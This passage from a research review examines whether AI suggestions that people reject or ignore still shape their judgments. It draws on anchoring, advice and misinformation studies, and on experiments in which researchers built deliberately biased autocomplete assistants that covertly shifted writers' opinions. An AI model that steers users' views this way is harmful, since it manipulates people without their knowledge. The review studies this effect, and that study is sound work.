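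Strack and Mussweiler instead proposed selective accessibility, in which considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a very long river and recalls, for example, that it crosses much of the United States from north to south. Those facts are still in mind when she makes her own estimate. In one test, students compared the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral with a high or low number of metres, then made an estimate of their own. The anchors left estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions concerned the same dimension, such as height, but only 0.24 apart when the second concerned another, such as width. If people had only kept the number in mind, the switch should have mattered much less. There were only eight students in each condition, so the exact figures are unreliable.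 The dice experiments also offer some support, because incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for legal professionals who saw a high sentencing demand than for those who saw a low one.

Frederick and Mochon described a third account, scale distortion, in 2012. After someone has thought about the weight of a small animal, 1,000 pounds seems like a larger amount. She may then give a lower figure for a giraffe because her use of the scale has changed, even though her belief about the giraffe's size hasn't.

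Suppose a manager rejects an AI forecast of 900 sales and then raises her own forecast from 500 to 600. If selective accessibility is right, she now has more reasons to expect high sales in mind, which may affect how much stock she orders, whereas under scale distortion she may order what she would have ordered anyway. Each account could hold for different tasks. To test which one applies, a researcher can also ask for a decision, or for a judgment on another scale, and compare those answers between randomly assigned groups.

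### Warnings, incentives and numbers seen in passing

*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) tested whether people could avoid anchoring if they tried. Students copied down an identification number of around 1,930, said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then estimated the number of physicians. Students without an anchor averaged 219. The researchers explained anchoring to several other groups, told them correctly that a large number would raise their estimates, and asked them to avoid this. Three of these groups still averaged between 487 and 539. Another group gave an estimate first, averaging 745, and then received the warning and a chance to revise. They lowered their answers, but not by enough. In a separate experiment, offering a restaurant dinner for the most accurate answer didn't reduce the effect.

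Most of the students didn't notice the influence. In an earlier experiment in the series, 79% of those who had an identification number said it had no effect on their estimate. The students who said this averaged 322, while students without a number averaged 221. Sorting people by what they say after exposure is post-treatment selection, but here it probably made the effect look smaller, because students with higher estimates were more likely to admit to being influenced. A survey that asked users whether a rejected output had affected them could therefore miss much of its effect.

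A developer also can't easily identify the users who are most susceptible. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures don't reliably identify which individuals are easier to anchor. Knowledge of the subject reduces anchoring in some cases. Wilson and colleagues found an anchoring effect on estimates of the number of UN member countries only among students who said they knew little about it. This may be consistent with the results for legal professionals, because a person can know how many countries belong to the UN, but no fact settles exactly how long a criminal sentence should be.

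Wilson and colleagues also argued that a number can act as an anchor even when nobody asks people to compare it with anything. They varied how much attention students had to pay to the identification number. Checking the colour of its ink had a small effect (a correlation of 0.16), checking it against a nearby number had a moderate one (0.29), and comparing it with the number of physicians had a large one (0.48). In another experiment, copying five pages of numbers raised estimates of future cancer cases, but copying one page did not.

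The evidence for these incidental effects is much weaker than for ordinary anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that they are reduced or null. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* criticises a 2008 study by Critcher and Gilovich that claimed such effects, and notes that Shanks and colleagues reached the same sceptical conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. Wilson's 79% doesn't support the claim, because that group included students who had compared the number directly with the quantity they were estimating.

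This suggests that AI outputs influence people who reject them much more than people who ignore them. A number that a user considers as a possible answer and then rejects may well influence her estimate, but one displayed at the edge of the screen while she works on something else probably has very little effect. Logs that combine the two cases would make the effect on people who read and rejected the number look smaller than it is.

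### Advice that people try to set aside

People often have good reason to use another person's advice because it may be right, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune provides no information about the United Nations. To measure unintended influence, a researcher has to separate it from this deliberate use. Koehler and Beauregard (2006) did this in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, using guesses about the years of 100 historical events, such as the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company.

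In their third experiment, 44 students guessed about each event, saw an earlier participant's guess, and then gave a final answer. Another 44 saw the earlier participant's guess first. The researchers asked them to write down what they would have guessed without seeing it, which was in effect their own Y(0), and then to give a final answer, using the earlier guess if they wished.

Students who had already seen the advice were bad at reporting what they would have guessed without it. Using an average that limits the influence of extreme errors, their "own" guesses were 22 years from the adviser's guess, compared with 57 years for students who had not yet seen the advice. Once both groups could use the advice, the distances fell to 14 and 22 years, respectively. People's accounts of what they would have thought are therefore a poor substitute for a control group, even when they give them immediately.

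Weight of advice would not have shown this effect. When calculated from each student's stated own guess, it was 0.38 for those who guessed before seeing the advice and 0.32 for those who saw the advice first, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students who saw the advice first ended up closer to the adviser, but most of their movement came before they wrote down their "own" guess, so the measure did not count it. An AI tool that shows its estimate before users have formed their own creates the same problem, even if it then asks for their independent view.

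Exposure also affected confidence in the adviser. Koehler and Beauregard asked everyone how likely the true year was to fall within a certain range around the adviser's guess. Students who had seen the advice first gave an average of 54.4%, and the others gave 48.8%, although by then both groups had the same information. The true year fell within the range for only 15 of the 100 events. The researchers call this an illusion of confirmation, in which students drifted towards the adviser's guess without realising how far, then took the agreement as a sign that the adviser was right. The same difference appeared in their two earlier experiments, but it was always modest, at three to six percentage points.

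The gap has other possible explanations. Students who wrote down a guess first may have become attached to it and judged the adviser more harshly, so part of the gap may come from commitment rather than exposure. Some of those who saw the advice first may not have tried hard to disregard it, since nothing in the experiment rewarded them for doing so. But the shift in "own" guesses was so large that it is hard to believe most people can simply disregard advice they have seen.

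In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told participants that the advice they received was useless, so they had no good reason to use it. Across four experiments, participants still adjusted their estimates towards it. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how much participants had meant to use the advice, and the adjustment that the researchers attributed to anchoring did not depend on the advice's quality. Among experiments on advice, this is the clearest evidence that people can discount a source completely and still move towards its advice.

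A rival explanation is that people follow some bad advice out of courtesy. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) discusses proposals that people take a token amount of advice so that the adviser will keep helping, or because a social norm requires it. Schultze and colleagues controlled for intended use of the advice, which counts against this explanation in their experiments. Courtesy also seems less relevant to software, although some people are polite to chatbots.

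People may find it easier to correct for bad information than to leave it out. Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter, in *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm*, had 159 people estimate the cost of a house from builders' quotations, some of which were invalid. Participants took in the invalid quotations and tried to correct for them later instead of ignoring them. People can't tell how much to correct an estimate if they don't know how much a number influenced it, as the students who received Wilson's warning after giving an estimate found.

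Unintended influence can sometimes improve judgments. Studies of advice consistently find that people give too little weight to other people's opinions and too much to their own. Koehler and Beauregard point out that contamination from good advice could partly offset this. A user who rejects an accurate AI estimate may still reach a better answer than she would have without seeing it.

### Evidence and claims that people are told to disregard

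Most AI writing suggestions are words rather than numbers, and some older research shows a similar effect with verbal answers. Koehler and Beauregard cite an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay (1993) in which people read a list of plausible answers to general knowledge questions and were told explicitly that the answers were wrong. They still gave answers from the list more often, and with more confidence, than they would have without seeing it.

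When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it didn't fully remove the effect. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* reports that appeals courts still treat the instruction as a sufficient safeguard, and tests ways to make it more effective.

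Inability to ignore information does not explain all of these results. Kassin and Sommers found in 1997 that mock jurors disregarded evidence when the judge excluded it because it wasn't credible, but not when the judge excluded it on a legal technicality. Jurors who hear a convincing confession on an illegal recording may still believe it and think that a just verdict should reflect it, since the legal reason for excluding it has no bearing on whether it is true.

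People also decline AI outputs for different reasons. One writer might delete a suggested sentence because it is clumsy or misplaced, though she believes it, while another might delete it because she thinks it is false. The juror experiments suggest that the first writer will be influenced more, but an acceptance log records the same rejection for both. Asking users why they declined could help researchers interpret the results, although grouping people by their answers would bring back post-treatment selection.

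People who accept that a claim was false can still reason from it. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, but a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants acknowledged the correction but still used the paint and gas to answer questions such as why there was so much smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The effect was smaller when the correction supplied another cause of the fire, probably because people no longer had a gap in the story to fill.

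The effect seems to be real but small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies and concluded that corrections eliminate most, but not all, of the influence of misinformation. The warehouse experiment is still a useful model for AI outputs because it separates whether a person believes a suggestion from whether she uses it. She might correctly say that she doesn't believe the suggestion, then use it to explain something else. A researcher who asked only whether she agreed with the suggestion would miss this.

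### Repetition, liking and belief

The original "mere exposure" finding concerns liking, though people often use the term for any effect of seeing something. Zajonc (1968) showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each. They gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often. A nonsense word can't be true or false, so the experiment couldn't test belief. The closest equivalent in an AI product would be a user who comes to like a phrase or brand name after the software has suggested it many times.

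The illusory truth effect is the tendency to believe a statement more after encountering it repeatedly. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students, in three sessions two weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. Ratings rose for statements that appeared in every session but not for new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth.

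The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes claims more believable, bears on rejected claims, but people seem to be less vulnerable to it if they judged the claim when they first saw it. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) found that asking people to rate the truth of statements at first exposure prevented repetition from making false ones more believable later, provided that people knew enough to recognise the error. A user who rejects a suggestion because she has checked it and found it false may have similar protection, but this may not extend to a user who dismisses a suggestion because it interrupted her, since she has not judged whether it is true.

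The other qualification is plausibility. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that seeing a false news headline once made people rate it as more accurate later, even if it carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed it. Repetition had no such effect on claims as absurd as the Earth being a perfect square, whereas in anchoring experiments even absurd numbers influence people's estimates. It would therefore be risky to assume that a model's absurd outputs are all harmless or all harmful, since their effect depends on whether they are numbers or claims.

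A higher truth rating may also reflect little genuine belief. Mikell and Powell point out in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* that genuine beliefs imply other beliefs and guide decisions. If people who rejected a suggested claim later rate it as slightly more likely to be true, researchers should also test whether they draw conclusions from it.

### How often people move away from what they reject

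Rejected information can also push judgments in the opposite direction. One way this happens is contrast, in which people use what they have seen as a standard of comparison. Strack and Mussweiler asked students whether the average winter temperature in the Antarctic was above or below a given number, either −20°C or −50°C, and then asked some of them to estimate the average for Hawaii. They did the same with the birth years of Aristotle and Kant. When the second question concerned a different place or person, the higher number led to lower estimates, by 0.68 standard deviations. Each condition had only eight students, and the effect was stronger for the temperature question.

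Contrast can also result from overcorrection. Wilson and colleagues note that people who realise that something has planted an idea in their minds often overcorrect when they try to remove its influence. Some jurors have reportedly tried so hard to ignore evidence against a defendant that they leaned in the defendant's favour. With anchors, people tend to correct too little. Whether people correct too much or too little presumably depends on how much they think they were influenced.

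In reactance, which Brehm described in 1966, people who feel that someone is trying to limit their freedom to choose may defend it by holding on to the forbidden option or turning against the recommended one. Pushy messages should cause reactance more often than a faint grey suggestion at the end of a sentence, though a suggestion that keeps coming back might irritate people enough to cause it.

Individual cases of people moving away from a message are easy to find, but an average shift away from it is much harder to find. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty and had them read about two studies, one concluding that it deters murder and one concluding that it doesn't. Both sides reported that their original views had become stronger. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported that a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq made conservatives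 more likely to believe that the weapons existed, and the idea of a "backfire effect" became widely known.

Later and larger studies mostly failed to find this backlash. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Guess and Coppock ran three survey experiments under conditions that should have favoured a backlash, including one on the death penalty, and found no evidence of it. The results differ partly because the studies measured opinion change differently. Lord and colleagues asked participants how much their opinions had changed, whereas Guess and Coppock compared the opinions of people randomly assigned to see different evidence. A person who has just criticised a study may sincerely report that she feels more strongly than before, even though her opinion is where it would have been anyway or has moved slightly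 towards the study's conclusion.

So the best default expectation is that people move slightly, on average, towards the arguments and factual corrections they read, even ones they dislike. These experiments don't rule out that a minority, hidden by the average, moves the other way, perhaps including writers who argue against an AI suggestion.

### What transfers to a rejected AI output

The experiments differ in what people saw and in who did the rejecting.

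| Experiments | What people saw | Who rejected it | Did participants record a rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary anchoring | A number | The participant | In effect, by answering "higher" or "lower" |
| Useless advice | A number | The experimenter | No |
| "Own guess" after advice | A number | Nobody, but the experimenter asked people to set it aside | No |
| Inadmissible evidence | Testimony or other evidence | The judge | No |
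| Continued influence | A factual claim | A later correction | Sometimes, when asked about the correction |
| Illusory truth | A statement | Often nobody | Only if they rated it false at first exposure |
| Backfire | Arguments or corrections | Participants who already disagreed | Usually not |

The findings about numbers should transfer best to AI outputs. An AI tool that displays a price, a probability or a sales forecast gives its user a possible answer to her question, much as an anchoring experiment does. Rejecting that answer also resembles judging that the true value is higher or lower. The AI's number is usually more informative than one from a wheel of fortune, so she also has a legitimate reason to move her estimate towards it. The anchoring and useless-advice experiments suggest that her estimate would still move towards it, though less, without that reason, and experiments on AI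 estimates can test this directly.

For arguments, the evidence is less direct. The experiments on jurors and on corrected misinformation show that verbal information can keep affecting people's judgments after they are told to disregard it. But no participant pressed a key to decline a sentence they could have used. Declining a sentence might protect people, because they have to evaluate it first, or it might make them think about it for longer. Experiments that tell people to disregard information can't show which effect is larger.

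Most of these experiments also measured the effect within a single session, with perhaps a few minutes between the exposure and the final judgment, though some illusory truth experiments measured belief weeks later. Autocomplete differs from nearly all of these experiments because it can show a person dozens of suggestions in an hour, many of which may lean the same way. Their effects could add up, or people could learn to stop reading the suggestions, in which case the results for numbers seen in passing would be the better guide.

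## Experiments with AI writing suggestions

Researchers, many of them at Cornell University, have studied how autocomplete influences people by having them write about a contested question while an assistant suggests text that favours one answer. These experiments provide good evidence that biased suggestions change opinions on average. The evidence about people who accept none of the suggestions is much weaker, although some news reports imply otherwise.

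### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A random third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested text arguing either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. When a writer paused, a continuation of the text appeared letter by letter, and the writer could press tab to accept each word. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction.

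These are intention-to-treat effects, averaged over everyone who had an assistant, including the roughly one quarter who accepted no suggestions. Compared with the group without AI, the two assistants shifted opinions by about the same amount in opposite directions, so merely having an assistant probably had little effect.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Instead, they asked participants afterwards what they had thought before writing, and found that the assistants had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Like the students in Koehler and Beauregard's experiments, participants could not fully separate their earlier view from what they had read since.

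Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, a team that included four of the five original researchers, then ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design in most detail. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose. People with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the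 list.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's side, while the control group did not. The gap of several weeks makes it less likely that people were defending an answer they remembered giving. Because the suggestions did not all lean the same way, a general drift in one political direction could not produce movement towards the AI on every topic.

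### Did people who accepted nothing change their minds?

About 30% of participants with autocomplete in the testing experiment accepted no suggested words. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That describes an average over everyone, which can move even if the people who accepted nothing did not. If the average shift was 0.45 points, for example, the 70% who accepted something could have moved by 0.64 and the rest not at all, or everyone could have moved by 0.45. Dolan went further, writing that the shift "occurred even among" those who accepted nothing, and a Science News subheading similarly stated that suggestions nudge people's views "even when users ignore them".

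The body of the Science News article says that participants, "including those who did not accept" any suggestions, moved almost half a point. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* has a similar phrase about people who didn't use the text. Both statements support only a claim about the average across all participants. Neither article gives a separate number for people who accepted no suggestions, and neither does Dolan, so the coverage doesn't establish that these people changed their minds. Williams-Ceci is suitably cautious when she says that mere exposure "may be enough".

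A separate figure for non-accepters would suffer from post-treatment selection, though researchers might be able to guess the direction of the bias. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true in the testing experiment, non-accepters would have started out further from the AI's side than the control group. If they ended up closer to it than the control group, that would be fairly strong evidence that they had moved. But enthusiasts for testing might also accept nothing, because they already know what they want to say. The experiment that recorded earlier opinions could provide a better answer if the researchers took everyone who had originally disagreed with the AI's side and compared those who had the assistant with those who didn't.

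### Does the writing itself change minds?

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues suspect that biased suggestions change what people write, and that the writing then changes what they think. They offer three possible explanations. People may adjust their stated attitudes to match their essays because a mismatch feels uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may treat their essays as evidence of what they believe (self-perception theory). Or writing may bring one side's arguments to mind more readily (biased scanning).

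Someone who accepted none of the suggestions could still be affected in any of these ways if they led her to write sentences more favourable to the AI's position. If she spent her essay rebutting them, dissonance and self-perception should leave her view unchanged or push it away from the AI's. Biased scanning could still pull her view towards the AI's, because she has to think about an argument to answer it. This resembles the selective accessibility explanation of anchoring, in which considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. If researchers found that people who argued against the suggestions had moved towards them, biased scanning would be the most natural of the three explanations.

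The comparison with the list of arguments is the main evidence that the writing matters. The abstract of the preprint *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* concludes that the added information does not fully explain the influence. That seems right, but unlike a list, autocomplete presents arguments one at a time, fits them to the writer's last sentence, and shows them just when she is deciding what to say next. Any of these differences could make an argument more persuasive, even if she never uses the suggested words. Testing a display-only version of the same autocomplete would show how much these differences matter.

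Other evidence for the writing explanation is less convincing. Jakesch and colleagues note that the assistant had a strong influence on people who accepted suggestions often. But those people also tended to agree with it already, so some of the apparent influence may be prior agreement. They also found that essays leaned towards the AI's side from the opening sentence, whereas they would have expected persuasive arguments to work gradually. This shows when the text changed, but not when opinions did, because the survey measured opinions only at the end.

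Williams-Ceci says the team did not design the experiments to identify how the suggestions influence people. The mechanism matters for people who decline suggestions, because if the influence comes mostly from writing the AI's words, declining the suggestions would prevent most of it.

### What writers do with suggestions they refuse

Bhat and colleagues studied the writing process more closely, using sessions from the 2023 social media experiment and their own interviews. They call what they observed "reactive writing." A writer normally starts by searching her memory for something to say. An assistant's suggestion interrupts that search, and she starts judging whether she agrees with it. If she does, she accepts it and then adapts it with her own examples and phrasing. One interviewee said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Another tried to type quickly, without pauses, so that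 the assistant couldn't interrupt.

The timing data support part of this description. Although people took nearly a third of their text from the assistant, they finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. Using the pauses people made in the control group, the researchers simulated how long suggestions would have been on screen there and got 72 seconds. They conclude that people spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions, out of roughly 250 seconds of writing. People presumably spent some of that time on suggestions they declined.

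To test whether the suggestions also influenced what people wrote about, Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness and access to news. The odds of a topic appearing in an essay were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only text that writers had typed themselves. If 20% of writers would raise a topic without seeing a suggestion about it, these ratios correspond to 50% and 29% raising it after seeing one.

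The typed text in the second ratio includes text by people who accepted other suggested words, so the ratio does not measure the effect of rejected suggestions. For example, someone might accept a suggested sentence about addiction and then type two more about her brother's phone. Those two sentences count as self-written, although they elaborate on the suggestion she accepted.

The writer may also have influenced the AI's choice of topics, because the assistant continued what she had typed. When Jakesch and colleagues built their assistant, they found that GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly against the side it was assigned. They had to add a hidden instruction just before each writer's latest sentence to keep its suggestions on the assigned side. Even then, only 62% of suggestions that completed a half-written sentence supported that side, compared with 86% of full-sentence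 suggestions. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

Researchers can avoid this second problem by randomly assigning the topics that an assistant favours. Poddar and colleagues did this in 2023 with 200 people who were writing introductions of themselves. They trained a language model to favour suggestions about interests, work or hospitality, and this affected which topics people discussed. In 2018, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos studied the tone of predictive text suggestions for reviews. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) reports that people in their study wrote more positive reviews when the suggestions were skewed positive, and more negative ones when they were skewed negative. But the finished texts in both experiments could contain suggested words that people had accepted, so a more positive review may show only that people accepted positive words, not that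 their opinions changed.

The interviews provide the most direct evidence about refused suggestions. One writer noticed early that the assistant was much more positive about social media than they were, resolved not to use its suggestions and set out to argue against them. This writer still accepted a few, partly to explore how the tool worked. Another person rejected a suggestion but kept thinking about it, "wanting to put my spin on" the idea. In the first case, the AI influenced the choice of subject, although the writer argued the opposite position. A topic count would record this as influence, and a measure of the essay's stance might record a shift away from the AI. Neither would show whether the writer's opinion had changed, and 19 interviews can't show how common such reactions are.

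### Seeing AI ideas with nothing to accept

Researchers can also study exposure by showing people AI ideas without a button to accept them. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before submitting an idea, participants ranked a set of examples by creativity, which made sure they read them. In the control condition, all the examples came from people. In the other conditions, ChatGPT had written a few or many of the examples, and the researchers varied whether they labelled these as AI ideas. The volunteers submitted 3,414 ideas.

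The AI examples had no detectable effect on the creativity of people's own ideas. The researchers scored creativity with a model whose ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.81, and the scores were almost the same across conditions (p = 0.97). The sample was large, and this is the clearest null result among these experiments.

But with many AI examples, participants' ideas differed more from one another than in the control condition, an effect that measuring only average creativity would have missed. The effect size was 0.26 without labels and 0.31 with them, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value in one condition exceeds every value in the other. Each participant saw ideas from earlier participants in the same condition. Over time, ideas grew more alike in the control condition but not in the conditions with many AI examples.

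The control group also saw examples, so these results compare the effect of AI ideas with that of human ones. They don't separate people who borrowed an AI idea from people who rejected it and thought of something else. The researchers measured adoption by how similar a submission was to the closest AI example, but two people can independently think of making a swing from a tyre.

AI suggestions don't always make people's ideas more varied. Bhat and colleagues found that people with an opinionated assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. This may be consistent with the tyre experiment, because an assistant that keeps arguing for one side offers a narrow set of ideas, while ChatGPT may have suggested uses for a tyre that earlier participants hadn't thought of. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites work by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of people's essays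 depended on how diverse the model's suggestions were.

### Suggestions about job candidates

In real workplaces, a rejected suggestion might matter most when it concerns a person. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people read the résumés of two equally qualified candidates for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, and then evaluated them from memory. Participants had to call up autocomplete suggestions at least eight times but didn't have to accept any. A random third saw suggestions about Jennifer that emphasised competence, such as "confident in financial analysis", another third saw ones that emphasised warmth, and the rest saw neutral ones. Suggestions about John were always neutral. The neutral group works as a placebo because the assistant interrupted its members just as often.

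The researchers report that the competence suggestions eliminated the gap between the salaries people proposed for the two candidates, and the University of Chicago repeats this in its summary. The averages were as follows.

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Salary for Jennifer | Salary for John | Gap | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 | 0.002 |
| Warmth | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 | 0.025 |
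| Competence | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 | 0.278 |

The gap was statistically significant in two groups and not in the third, but that doesn't mean the groups differed significantly from each other. The gap was $628 smaller with competence suggestions than with neutral ones. The test statistics that Liu and colleagues report imply a standard error of about $450 for that difference, which gives a p-value of around 0.16. The competence suggestions may have narrowed the gap, but chance could easily explain the difference. Hiring choices didn't differ reliably between groups either. About 45% of participants chose Jennifer with competence suggestions, 42% with neutral ones and 40% with warmth suggestions (p = 0.49).

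There is better evidence that the suggestions affected how likeable Jennifer seemed. Each group had a little over 220 people. When asked whom they would enjoy working with, 126 people given competence suggestions chose her, compared with 149 given neutral suggestions and 158 given warmth suggestions (p = 0.006). Liu and colleagues interpret this as a possible backlash against a woman who seems assertive. A simpler explanation is that the assistant made her sound colder. When a participant wrote something negative about Jennifer, the competence version could supply phrases such as "less approachable in group settings".

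This experiment provides little information about people who declined the suggestions, because participants accepted about three quarters of them. The researchers found no consistent association between how many suggestions people saw or accepted and how they judged Jennifer. One might expect an association if all the influence came from accepted words, but its absence is weak evidence against that, because participants chose how much to accept and the effects were small. Participants could also see their own evaluations when they rated the candidates' traits, so the ratings may partly reflect AI phrases on the screen rather than a lasting impression of Jennifer.

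### Warnings and awareness

People rarely noticed that the assistants were biased. About three quarters of participants in the 2026 experiments found the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of participants whose views opposed the assistant's slant noticed the bias, compared with 10% of those whose views matched it. Yet fewer of them said the assistant had affected their argument (about 20%, compared with 34%). They also accepted fewer suggestions, so they may have judged its influence by how much of its text they used.

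In the experiment that had recorded earlier opinions, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted detectably less than those of people who received no warning. The team had expected the advance warning to help, because similar measures have worked against misinformation. Wilson and colleagues had a similar result when they warned students about anchoring.

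Still, the experiment is strong evidence only against the idea that a warning solves the problem, and it can't rule out a modest benefit. It divided 1,097 people between a control group and groups that saw different warnings or no warning, so each group may have had around 270 people. If answers typically vary by about one point, comparing groups of that size would probably fail to detect the effect of a warning that removed a third of the shift.

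Labelling ideas as AI-generated made no overall difference in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment either. But among people who considered themselves uncreative, labels weakened the effect of heavier exposure to AI ideas, so their own ideas were less similar to the AI's. People who considered themselves highly creative adopted AI ideas to the same extent with or without labels.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside each biased suggestion. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before using AI so that he knows the initial idea is his. These notes would at least give him a record to compare with his later views, but the experiments did not test whether writing them first reduces AI's influence.

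### How long the effect lasts

These experiments measured opinions shortly after people had seen the suggestions, but not later. The 2026 study also surveyed people several weeks beforehand to record their initial opinions. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary, but they didn't test this. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that the team was studying how long the effects last. Three years later, Dolan still lists this as an open question, along with whether repeated exposure adds to the effect.

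A follow-up survey looks feasible. Jakesch and colleagues later invited people from their experiment and its pilot studies back to learn what the research had been about, and 1,469 completed that task. Asking for their opinion of social media before explaining the study would have provided a delayed measurement at little extra cost. Without that measurement, it is unclear whether a writer whose opinion shifts half a point after a single essay returns to her original view by the following week, or whether an assistant she uses every day keeps shifting her opinion in the same direction.

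## Experiments with AI advice on judgments and decisions

AI advice usually consists of one answer to one question, such as a forecast or a diagnosis, whereas a writing assistant makes dozens of suggestions in a session and a writer can accept only some of them. Researchers studying advice can therefore record people's initial answers and whether they kept them after seeing the AI's. Experiments have found changes in how confident people are, whether they answer at all, and how they judge later cases on their own. Most report averages over everyone who saw the advice, and only a few show much about the people who rejected it.

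### Confidence in an answer that stays the same

A person can keep her answer and become less sure of it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School looked for this effect. Participants talked briefly with another player in a money-sharing game and decided how much to give that player. They then predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence in the prediction. Next, the researchers showed them an estimate that was labelled as coming from an AI but had been set above or below their prediction. Finally, participants made a new prediction and rated their confidence again.

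People were less confident after the advice, and confidence fell further among those who rejected it. Weight of advice would not capture this drop in anyone who repeated their first prediction.

But the experiment had no group that made both predictions without advice, and people might become less sure of a guess simply from making it twice. The larger fall in confidence among people who rejected the advice is even harder to interpret, because confident people were more likely to reject it. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 14% of the confident ones moved towards the advice, compared with 48% of the less confident. Someone whose confidence varies between 60 and 80 is more likely to reject advice when she happens to be at 80, and her next rating will probably be lower whatever she sees in between. People who accepted the advice were also rating a new prediction the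 second time, one that the AI's estimate supported.

A control group that received no advice would solve most of this. Researchers could then compare everyone who started out confident across the two groups, whether or not they later changed their judgment.

AI can also make people less certain without giving them an answer to reject. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed a trial that randomly assigned people to reflect on their careers with guidance from a chatbot built on GPT-4o or to work through the same programme as a written survey. Compared with the survey, the chatbot made people less committed to their career plans and more doubtful.

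The explanation for this result is less certain. The survey presented each decision once, whereas the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and the people it questioned most ended up the most doubtful. The repeated questions may have caused the doubt, but people who already had doubts may also have hesitated more and so received more questions.

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation. They chose details that the language model in their experiments almost always got wrong. People could decline any question, and blank answers and random typing also counted as declining.

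In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The fourth main experiment is the most relevant to exposure, because the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The results below give the average share of each kind of response, and the remainder were wrong answers.

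| Group | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer displayed, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
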